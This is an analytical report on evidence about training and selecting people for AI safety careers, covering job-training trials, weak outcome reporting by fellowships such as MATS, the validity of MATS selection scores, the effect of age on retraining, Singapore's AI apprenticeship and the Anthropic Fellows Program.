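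Both groups in each trial had passed the same screening, so screening cannot explain the difference between them. Screening may still have been necessary, because nobody knows whether the courses would have helped people who failed it.

Katz and colleagues consider three explanations. Employers may provide too little training in transferable skills because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. These organisations may also react quickly when demand for a skill rises, so their trainees benefit from a temporary shortage. Or the courses may hardly matter, and the benefit may come from coaching and from introductions to employers who would normally ignore such candidates.

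Two arguments favour the explanation about employers. People offered training moved into better-paid occupations instead of just working more, and the gains lasted longer than a brief shortage would. The newer Per Scholas results weaken the second argument, because the gain in years nine and ten was small enough to be due to chance.

Some evidence also suggests that the courses mattered. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment at first tried to place about half their participants directly into jobs, without training. Staff thought the results were poor, and both organisations largely gave up the approach. Participants who joined later, when nearly everyone got training first, had larger earnings gains, but the difference could easily be chance. The comparison was also not a fair test, because Tessler and colleagues found that the support meant to help people learn on the job was not ready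 in time.

The explanation about employers fits AI safety well, because a nonprofit that may lose its trainees to better-paying AI companies has good reason to hire people who already know the work. A donor who pays for training, however, does not need to care which safety organisation benefits.

The trials do not show whether graduates took jobs that other people would have had. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job hunting displaced other job seekers, but only where unemployment was high. They argue that programmes aimed at occupations with a shortage of workers should displace fewer people. Year Up may have led to some new jobs, since several employers created entry-level positions after seeing what its interns could do.

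Not every programme of this kind works. A later manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28%, but three health care programmes with courses of six to eight months had no detectable effect within three years. People offered places in those three got little more training than the control group, and the jobs paid less.

### How far these jobs are from research

Per Scholas trainees who went into information technology most often became computer support specialists, and next most often network and systems administrators. The 15-week course prepared people for standard industry exams. In the WorkAdvance trial, 87% of the people at Per Scholas were unemployed when they applied, and the control group earned less than $16,000 a year in the second and third years. A decent entry-level job raises an income that low by a large percentage.

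Applicants to AI safety fellowships start from a very different position. Of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the MATS fellowship, 28% had a doctorate or were working on one. When MATS asked what they would have been doing that winter without the programme, 37% said alignment research (13% with a mentor and 24% without one), and another 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. People often misjudge what they would have done, but these answers suggest that a MATS control group would have a much higher share of successes than the 18% at Per Scholas.

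Per Scholas also chose people differently from MATS, which looks for the strongest candidates it can get. Per Scholas rejected applicants who seemed unlikely to finish, as well as those qualified enough to find a job easily without its help. MATS's approach suits a programme that wants a high placement rate, but one that wants to enlarge the field should probably copy Per Scholas. For a scheme aimed at mid-career adults, that would mean giving some preference to able engineers who have never heard of AI safety over those who already publish on it.

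The trials show that a few months of training can get people into technical work that most of them would not otherwise have reached. This is encouraging for the routine engineering in AI evaluation, but it is weak evidence about alignment research, where no industry exam can show that a trainee has learned to choose good questions.

### What AI safety programmes publish

In 2026 a specialist in programme evaluation audited the published evidence from 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows programme. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. None had published a comparison group, whether from a lottery, from matching or from following up rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.

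Donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes. Here are the best-known claims from three of them.

| Programme | Claim | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 78% of survey respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it | A report on its alumni, about two years old | Answers from the 54% who did not respond; separate figures for "possibly" and "probably"; a comparison group |
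| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts only | Any impact report or survey response rate; a comparison group |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" | Its public materials | A definition of an impactful role; the number of graduates counted; the method |

MATS also reports how many of its alumni work in alignment, but non-response alone makes such a figure very uncertain. If 46% of alumni answer a survey and 80% of them work in the field, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%. The true share is probably towards the upper end, since many people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their careers, though those who have left the field have less reason to reply.

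Even if the LASR Labs figure is accurate, it may be little evidence of the programme's effect, because the programme takes only 12 to 16 people at a time and strict selection could produce a similar rate by itself. BlueDot's 25% is lower, but it is hard to interpret because nobody outside knows which jobs count. BlueDot has raised $35 million, so it could presumably afford to measure its effect. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who went on to work in the field may not have needed it.

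Roughly a third of surveyed MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor saw this as a warning sign, because people willing to do months of unpaid research are the most likely to have entered the field by another route. But this is weak evidence, because the alumni answered after learning how useful the programme had been, and some had savings or a job to return to.

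Hardly anyone has tried to find out whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. The closest evidence is a statement by 80,000 Hours that 15 placements from its headhunting went to candidates the employer was not otherwise considering. A fellowship could get better evidence by asking each employer, at the time of hiring, who else was on the shortlist and what would have happened if the fellow had not applied.

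### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor's remedy is to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed, using the regression discontinuity design that the British evaluators preferred for Upskill in Cyber. Other researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. Fellowships already hold most of the data, so they could do it for past cohorts:

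1. Choose the outcome and publish the plan before looking at any results. The auditor suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the application scores from the programme's records and find the people just above and just below the line.
3. Look up what they are doing now on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so that nobody has to answer a survey. The person who does this should not know who was admitted.
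4. Check whether the outcome jumps at the line.

Applicants gave their data for an admission decision, so a programme would also need their consent or another legal basis to use it in research.

The small cohorts are a serious problem. Suppose 60% of people just above the line work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 40% of those just below. Detecting a gap that large with the usual 80% probability takes about 95 people on each side. If a quarter of a 120-person MATS cohort were close enough to the line to count, MATS would need three or four cohorts, and LASR Labs would need more than 20. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 390 people on each side. These numbers are for a simple comparison of two groups, and a full discontinuity analysis needs more people. The auditor therefore proposes pooling data from several programmes, which would give an average effect but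 not show which programme produced it.

MATS poses a further difficulty because it has no single admissions cutoff. Its mentors choose their own fellows, and in winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. One mentor may have narrowly rejected an applicant who was another mentor's first choice. Analysts would have to compare near misses separately for each mentor, which leaves very few people in each comparison.

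Some rejected applicants will also join another fellowship or get into the same one later. In a small early trial of Year Up, about 30% of the control group eventually took part in the programme, which made the later results hard to interpret. For AI safety, the design would measure how much more valuable one fellowship is than the next best option, and that difference could be small even if fellowships as a whole matter a great deal.

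A staff member at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that the design focuses on the wrong people. They roughly estimated that the three best participants in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and said that none of the three was near the cutoff. The auditor replied that such people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff.

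Both could be right, because different decisions depend on different people. A donor deciding whether a fellowship should exist needs to know how much it helps its most successful fellows, but the case for taking 70 people instead of 60 depends on how much it would help the extra ten. Large-scale retraining would take many more people, so the right group to study is applicants who narrowly missed a place.

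### The reply from MATS

In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme's main goal is to "accelerate talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible", and that it does not aim for every hire to depend on the programme. MATS picks the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, computing and support. Kidd argued that applicants with a better option, such as a job at a safety organisation, would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and has less prestige.

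He also pointed to the alumni survey, in which 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Some alumni credit MATS with larger effects. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he runs, would not exist without it. Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus thinks its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS helped bring it forward by more than a year.

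Several people suggested that MATS fill one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd opposed this. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters, and even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers, and he regards them as the programme's main clients. They choose the fellows, and MATS can't make them work with people they don't want. Good mentors are also scarcer than good fellows. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, senior appointments and important research, typically appear six to 18 months after the programme, which he considers a long wait.

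These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but they do not apply to a study of past applicants. As the auditor pointed out, such a study would not make any cohort worse or force any mentor to take an unwanted fellow. The wait is not much of an obstacle either, because 18 months have already passed for everyone who applied before the spring of 2025. Researchers could also easily measure speed by comparing how long fellows and near misses took to find their first job in the field.

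Whether the field gains more from earlier starts or from additional people depends on how long those people stay. If 120 fellows each start work six months sooner than they otherwise would have, the field gains 60 years of work. If 20 of them would otherwise never have entered and each stays for five years, it gains 100 years. Kidd's short timelines make speed more valuable, because six months matters more to someone who expects only two or three more years of useful research.

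Kidd had reservations about outside evaluation too. He suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because it had trouble raising money, while better-funded programmes had less need to. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has made several detailed studies of MATS's impact but has never published them. Kidd thought the funder's staff might judge impact better than independent evaluators, because the real aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, and short-term measures might mislead. He agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, and said he would fund one if that were not a conflict of interest.

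That is a fair warning about measuring the value of research, but it is much simpler to establish whether someone works in AI safety. Programmes already claim to do this when they publish a placement rate.

Kidd conceded that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could perhaps improve quickly. He suggested having experts rate each fellow's final research, or building a database that tracks the careers of everyone in the field. MATS is working on a new impact analysis. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which reports a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome, and tries to account for people who did not reply. The assessment still has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

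## Do the selection scores of AI safety programmes predict research performance?

MATS has compared its fellows' application scores with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Scores on a coding test used in admissions were almost unrelated to those ratings, and the analyst recommended dropping the test. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted.

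The comparison is part of a set of 31 analyses of MATS selection data, dated 10 May 2026. The set is a working document with no named author, meant to help plan the autumn 2026 selection. Its commentary does not always match its tables, which are the better guide. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the analyst writes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%.

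### How MATS selected fellows in 2026

For summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally, where earlier it had largely left this to the mentors. The 2,200 or so applications went through three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against fixed criteria. On the track for experimental research, they combined these scores into a composite, and about 600 people with the highest composites went on.
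3. Applicants chose particular mentors, who reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

Research skills make up 50% of the composite, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical skills, machine learning engineering counts for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in a neighbouring field, and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one, which puts anyone changing fields at a disadvantage. For example, a biologist who scores 3 for research skills would have a composite 0.6 points lower than an AI safety researcher with the same scores, a large gap when people in the last stage averaged about 2.5.

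The analyst uses AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score separates accepted from rejected applicants. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which applicants at least one mentor would rank. Much of this is circular, because mentors normally saw only the applicants whom the composite had let through. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68. Mentors who study the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research experience, while those who work on control favoured software engineering and soft skills.

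### The coding test predicted admission but not ratings

Three earlier MATS cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) took the same standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. Mentors later rated each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table uses the average of these four ratings and is based on MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

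| Cohort | Applicants with a test score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation of test with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

For the first two cohorts, "admitted" means the applicant passed the mentors' bar, which is close to getting an offer. The AUCs are hard to interpret because reviewers probably looked at the coding scores when deciding. The analyst also gave a score of zero to anyone caught cheating.

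The correlations with ratings are small and imprecise. The pooled correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05. The analyst calls the lack of a relationship "a robust finding" and advises MATS to "drop or de-emphasize" the test.

### Why a useful test can look useless among fellows

Fellows' scores cover a narrower range than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and research performance, as it does for employees who have passed a hiring test. If MATS had admitted the 8% of applicants with the highest coding scores, a correlation of 0.30 among all applicants would have shrunk to about 0.12 among fellows.

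But MATS did not select on coding scores alone, or the AUC would have been 1. AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 imply that fellows' coding scores were still roughly 90% as spread out as applicants' scores. That much narrowing would lower a correlation of 0.30 only to about 0.28.

Another effect of selection probably matters more. MATS considers several strengths, so someone with a poor coding score has to be unusually good at something else to get in. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 25 code well and have research experience, 25 only code well, 25 only have research experience, and 25 have neither strength. Coding well adds one point to a person's later rating, and research experience adds two. The programme admits everyone with at least one of these strengths.

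| Codes well | Research experience | Later rating | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| No | No | 0 | No |

Among all 100 applicants, the good coders would average 2 points and the poor coders 1. Among the 75 people admitted, both groups would average 2, because every poor coder who got in has research experience. The coding test would therefore look worthless, even though coding well adds a point for everyone. If research experience added three points, the admitted good coders would average 2.5 and the admitted poor coders 3, so the correlation would be negative.

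The MATS data fit this explanation. Coding scores had some of their most negative correlations with commitment to the mission, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. A programme that accepts some strong coders who are only moderately committed, and some very committed people who are only moderate coders, will produce a negative correlation between the two. Coding skill itself seems unlikely to make people care less about AI safety. The correlations between coding scores and research execution were much closer to zero, at −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04.

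A simple model gives an idea of how much validity this could hide. Assume MATS admits the 10% of applicants who make the best overall impression. Let *R* be the coding test's correlation with later ratings among all applicants, *a* its correlation with the overall impression, and *b* the correlation between the impression and later ratings. Selecting the top 10% removes a share *k* = 0.83 of the variance in impressions. If all these measures follow bell curves, the coding test's correlation with ratings among fellows is

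*r* = (*R* − *k* · *a* · *b*) / √((1 − *k* · *a*²)(1 − *k* · *b*²)).

The AUCs imply a value of about 0.45 for *a*. Nobody knows *b*, so the table gives results for a mediocre admissions process and a very good one.

| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Correlation among fellows if *b* = 0.3 | Correlation among fellows if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
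| 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.23 |

On these assumptions, the observed −0.09 corresponds to a validity of about 0.03 to 0.11 among all applicants, and the top of the 95% interval corresponds to 0.16 to 0.23. If mentors' ratings are as unreliable as supervisors' ratings usually are, these figures should all be nearly a third higher. The test was therefore probably a weak predictor of how mentors would rate people, but it may have been of some use.

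MATS could replace this guesswork with a proper estimate because, unlike most employers, it has the scores of everyone who applied. It could use them to correct for selection on all the recorded traits together. The correction would be reliable if those traits account for most of the admission decisions.

### Should MATS drop the test?

Two other results favour keeping the coding test in some form. In 2026 MATS sent 14 people to the last stage because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 ordinary entrants with the lowest composites. The coding test therefore identified several people whom mentors wanted and the composite had missed, though the numbers are tiny and a mentor's ranking is not evidence of good research.

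The other result comes from a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for applicants to the MATS stream they run together. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who completed the task, results correlated 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the composite. Both intervals include zero, and the analyst warns that these applicants had already passed several rounds of selection. If the difference between the two correlations is real, a coding test may be more useful for choosing evaluators, who do a lot of engineering, than for choosing alignment researchers.

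De-emphasizing coding scores seems better than dropping them. A validity of around 0.1 is too low to justify turning away someone who is otherwise promising, but MATS has little idea how people with very low coding scores would do. It could find out by asking a few willing mentors to take fellows regardless of their coding scores, much as the Army took pilot trainees regardless of their test scores in 1943.

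### What all the application data predicted together

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, the number of skills in each applicant's background and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0.

All three figures are too high, because the analyst fitted the formula to the same fellows used to test it. With about nine features and only 67 fellows in cohort 8.0, even random numbers would explain about 14% of the variance on average. The standard adjustment lowers the 34% to about 23% and the 26% to about 12%. The 8% in cohort 7.0 could easily be due to chance.

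The analyst concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy", but the later results are respectable by the standards of work psychology. Explaining 12% or 23% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 or 0.48. Structured interviews, the best method in Sackett and colleagues' revised table, have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, even after a correction for unreliable ratings that the MATS figures lack.

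Human reviewers' scores seem to account for most of this predictive power. The reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores explained 16% of the variance in cohort 8.0 and 18% in 9.0. A language model's counts of the skills on each CV explained only 5% and 6%, or about 1% after adjustment. The full 2026 system might do better because it turns the counts into more detailed scores, which the analyst did not recreate for older cohorts.

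Mentors also chose the fellows they later rated, so a good first impression from an application may have raised their ratings. This would make the reviewers' scores look more predictive than they are.

References did not help predict performance beyond the reviewers' scores. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. With only 86 fellows, either difference could be due to chance. The second could also be another result of selecting on several traits at once.

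### How good are mentors' ratings as a measure of research?

The four ratings a mentor gives are correlated. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor explains 60 to 69% of their variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings. The analyst attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a person influences every judgement, though good researchers may also actually be good at several things. Either way, half of the average rating comes from knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and there is no reason to expect a coding test to predict either.

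A more serious problem is that measures of success correlate only weakly with each other. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, and between −0.03 and 0.08 with whether the fellow later published. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to research ability, and a test that predicted one well could fail to predict the others.

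Mentors' average ratings of fellows have stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 since cohort 6.0, and the analyst infers that changes in selection made no visible difference to quality. But mentors probably judge fellows against others they have supervised, so if each cohort were better than the last, they might raise their standards and give similar ratings.

### Can a test measure research taste?

In 2026 MATS also tried to test research taste directly. Applicants had to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. Each mentor decided whether to require the test, and 393 people took it. These are the results from MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*:

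| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) | 64 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) | 53 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) | 46 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) | 35 |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 3 (12%) | 64 |

The test predicted who would be ranked about as well as the composite did for the same people, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.62. Its scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the two measure different things. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of the test, which suggests that the test is fairly consistent.

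It is less clear that the test measures research taste. Mentors who asked for the test presumably looked at the results, so their rankings partly reflect their trust in it. Applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI scored as high as the best honest group, and any it missed would also have scored near the top. Mentors had not yet rated the 2026 fellows when the analyst wrote, so there was no evidence on whether the test predicted performance.

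A test of research taste also needs agreed correct answers, and experts disagree about what good taste is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, others agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

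After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. It reached 83% when the first researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, but that figure rests on only 19 comparisons. Proposals by the same model on the same question may also be unusually similar in quality. A test might therefore still identify people with very bad taste. But ranking the better applicants by their agreement with one expert would mostly measure whether they share that expert's preferences.

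### First impressions of new researchers

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, thinks most assessments of newcomers are unreliable. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post from early 2023, he points out that applications contain little information and reviewers spend little time on them. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI, for example, were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. He finds research taste especially hard to judge because nearly everyone starts with badly thought-out ideas and improves with practice.

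Chan was told at a 2015 workshop that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. Beth Barnes of METR told him she had probably scored below the normal admission threshold on the coding test for a machine learning bootcamp. During the course, she found she was not much slower than people with strong reputations as programmers. A strict cutoff on the coding test could therefore have excluded someone who now runs one of the field's main evaluation organisations. However, both stories come from people who succeeded, so they cannot show how often such assessments are wrong.

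In late 2024 Chan wrote that the problem had become more relevant. More people wanted to enter the field and more mentors had gone back to their own research, so programmes relied more on simple rules to judge applicants.

Little evidence supports selecting applicants by simple rules based on their CVs. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, had 85 applicants when it hired an engineer in 2022. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA’s Full-Stack Engineer* (AK. and Ben_West, 2022) tested whether years of experience, senior job titles, degrees, typing errors or work at a big technology company predicted who passed each stage. None was a statistically significant predictor. However, only eight people passed the trial task, so the analysis could have missed even a large effect. It also measured only success in getting hired, not performance in the job.

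### Publication records

Earlier research is the more promising predictor. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict which fellows would publish, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the predictions. The analyst again tested the formula on the fellows used to fit it, and one of the cohorts had only 21 people, so the true AUCs are probably lower.

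Studies of academic careers have had similar results. Haslam and Laham followed junior scholars for ten years and found that only the quality of their early publications predicted the quality of their later ones. Researchers in Poznań tracked 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Very few who started with low output ever reached the top of their field, according to Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026).

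That study based its prediction on early output between five and 14 years after a scientist's first publication, a decade of work and far more than any fellowship applicant can offer. Success brings better jobs, funding and collaborators, which help a scientist to keep publishing. The study also left out anyone who stopped publishing before 25 years had passed.

Publication records help little in choosing among people from other occupations, because most of them have never had a reason to publish. A 40-year-old engineer with no papers may lack research ability or may never have tried research. Chan considers a long work trial more informative than an application or an interview, though still far from conclusive. A few weeks of paid research would at least give a programme some of the engineer's work to judge.

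## What happens when mid-career people move into AI work?

Several programmes have moved working adults into AI jobs, though most admit only people who can already program. The closest precedent for a test-and-train scheme, in Singapore, produces engineers rather than researchers. AI safety has a few routes of its own, and people in the field disagree about whether experienced professionals should have to take the same fellowships as recent graduates.

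### Does age make retraining harder?

Older trainees do slightly worse on average and take longer. *A lifespan development perspective and meta‐analysis* (Davenport, Young and colleagues, 2022) pooled 60 samples with about 10,000 people and found that age correlated at −0.14 with performance in training and 0.19 with the time people needed.

A correlation of −0.14 is small. If the ages of trainees on a course have a standard deviation of ten years, the average 45-year-old would score 0.28 standard deviations below the average 25-year-old, and a random 45-year-old would still outscore a random 25-year-old about 42% of the time. Some of the studies compared separate older and younger groups and found gaps larger than one standard deviation. Those studies probably compared people at opposite ends of adult life, so they are a poor guide to how a 40-year-old engineer would do.

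IZA World of Labor, which summarises research for policymakers, adds that older adults vary more than younger adults in how well they learn new skills, which is a good reason to test individuals and ignore their age. It also warns that the studies are not experiments, so the estimates may be biased. For example, if employers send only their keenest older staff on courses, the true age gap is wider than the estimates suggest.

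Davenport and colleagues found no evidence that pacing or teaching method changed the effect of age, so courses for older people may not need a different style of teaching. Extra time is probably the safest allowance for organisers to make.

Recruiting older people may be harder than teaching them. *Stereotypes and the Older Worker*, in strategy+business, reports that Thomas Ng and Daniel Feldman tested six common stereotypes about older workers against some 400 studies and found all but one false. The exception was that older workers are less willing to take part in training. A scheme that relies on volunteers will therefore miss many older workers.

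Once in a job, older workers are on average as productive as younger ones and do more to help and mentor colleagues, according to SHRM-SIOP's *Engaging and Retaining Mature Workers*. But that finding covers older workers in general, and people who change occupation can no longer use some of their expertise. Job knowledge predicts performance much better than years of experience do, so the value of a career changer's background depends on how much of their old knowledge the new job requires. A statistician who has designed drug trials already knows how to rule out mundane explanations for a result, which is much of the work in AI evaluation. An office manager could do nearly the same job at an AI safety organisation as anywhere else.

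### Singapore's AI apprenticeships

AI Singapore, a national programme, began training its own engineers because it could not hire them. In 2018 it had four engineers and data scientists and a target of 100 AI projects for local companies. Its first recruitment round attracted more than 300 CVs, but only ten came from Singaporeans, and it hired one of those ten. The founder of its AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP), who recounts this in *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP's Growth and Impact*, designed the programme for people who had taught themselves machine learning but had none of the real project experience that employers demanded.

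Anyone who meets the basic conditions can take the entrance test, which is a large work sample. Applicants get a dataset they have never seen, look for patterns in it, build several machine learning models and justify their choices. AI Singapore's *AIAP® Assessment* explains that reviewers also check whether the results are reproducible. Those who do well present their work at a technical interview and solve a case study in a group.

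AI Singapore expects applicants to its apprenticeship to already be able to build and deploy machine learning models and use cloud computing. In 2024, apprentices studied intensively for two months, then worked on a company's project for seven months. Those aged 40 or over could stay three months longer to get more experience. The programme now lasts six or nine months and pays S$4,000 a month.

The only available figures on competition for places come from Vertical Institute's *AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP)* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells preparatory courses. It reports 157 applicants for 13 places in 2018 and 434 applicants for 66 places in a 2025 batch. The acceptance rate therefore rose from 8% to 15%, although the company describes the programme as increasingly selective. The post also reports that 80% of successful applicants have no computer science degree, and that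 many spend several months preparing. Their training therefore takes longer than the programme's nine months, and they pay for the first part themselves.

AI Singapore does not appear to publish a completion rate. Apprentices have a strong reason to finish. AI Singapore's *What if I decide to drop out of AIAP?* states that anyone who leaves must repay both the stipend and the programme fee. After six months, the stipend alone would come to S$24,000. This condition probably deters people with families and mortgages more than it does recent graduates.

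The job figures are very good. The National University of Singapore's *Information Session 2* advertises that over 90% of graduates get AI roles within six months. In February 2026 the country's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the programme had trained over 400 people since 2018. It said over 85% had taken AI engineering-related roles across the economy and the remaining 15% had joined AI Singapore itself. Those shares leave no graduates unemployed or back in their old occupations, which is hard to believe of 400 people over eight years. The ministry may have counted only graduates whose jobs it knew.

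Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how many graduates in each recent cohort had gone to AI Singapore or its affiliates, and how the programme made sure its placement rate reflected real demand. MDDI (2026) referred him to the answer from the day before, which gave no figures for individual cohorts.

If the 15% is right, AI Singapore hired about 60 graduates. Those hires would inflate the placement rate if the jobs existed only to employ them, but they also helped to ease the kind of shortage of qualified supervisors that slowed the FAA. AI Singapore's full-time engineers supervise the apprentices, and AI Singapore's *AIAP Inaugural Alumni Day* notes that the mentors are often former apprentices. The companies whose problems the apprentices work on share the cost. AI safety organisations could also keep some graduates as supervisors, though they would have to find the money for it.

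For comparison, Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reports that 44% of 8,000 people who completed the country's subsidised career transition courses in information technology found new roles or employment within six months. Those courses do not have AIAP's demanding entrance test, so much of the difference in placement may come from whom the apprenticeship admits. A person who can already build and deploy a model has a fair chance of finding an AI job without the apprenticeship. Nobody seems to have tracked the applicants AIAP rejected.

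The apprenticeship has also stayed small. When it had produced over 300 graduates, its founder hoped to produce 100 to 150 a year. About two years later, the ministry put the total at "over 400", an average of about 50 a year since 2018. Retraining for ordinary technology jobs is much larger in scale. MDDI credits two other schemes with moving more than 1,000 and 8,000 mid-career workers into technology roles within three years, including software and cloud computing jobs.

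It is also unclear how many apprentices were mid-career. The first batch was for people early in their careers, and the second, with 26 apprentices, began to admit graduates with more than three years of work experience (AI Singapore's *AI Apprenticeship Programme Batch #2*). In May 2025, Singapore announced 400 more training places at AI Singapore over three years, open to both mid-career novices and experienced practitioners (EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces*, 2025).

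AIAP shows that people without a computing degree can learn to do professional AI engineering if they start with some skill and get months of supervised practice. That is encouraging for AI evaluation, which also requires people to build reliable software and produce reproducible results. AIAP provides little evidence about whether people can learn the research taste that alignment research requires, because apprentices start with a problem that a company has already chosen and can check their answer by running the model on new data. AIAP's graduates in Singapore could also look for work across a whole economy, while AI safety has a few dozen small employers.

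### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the AI safety fellowship that most clearly aimed to attract experienced people. Anthropic announced it in December 2024 with a stated focus on helping mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety research, although people at any career stage could apply. The pilot had room for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full-time for six months and each aim to write a paper. Later advertisements dropped the emphasis on mid-career applicants and invited promising technical people "regardless of previous experience".

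Anthropic fellows now stay for four months and receive $3,850 a week, a little over $65,000 in total, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a selection process with a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Applicants must be able to program fluently in Python. They do not need publications or machine learning experience, but relevant work experience improves their chances.

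By late 2026 more than 200 people had taken part in the fellowship, and Anthropic reported that over 65% of them had published work from it. Anthropic had earlier advertised that over 80% of fellows produced papers. The later figure may be lower because recent fellows have not finished their papers, or because more projects fail now that the programme is more than ten times the size of the pilot.

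The figures for jobs also vary. Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts states that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, while Rumage gives a range of 25 to 50% for different cohorts. The newest figure is that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on AI safety. If that share applies to most of the 200, roughly 70 people joined, well above the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic in 2025. Either the company's safety staff has grown quickly, largely through this programme, or the 2025 count was too low.

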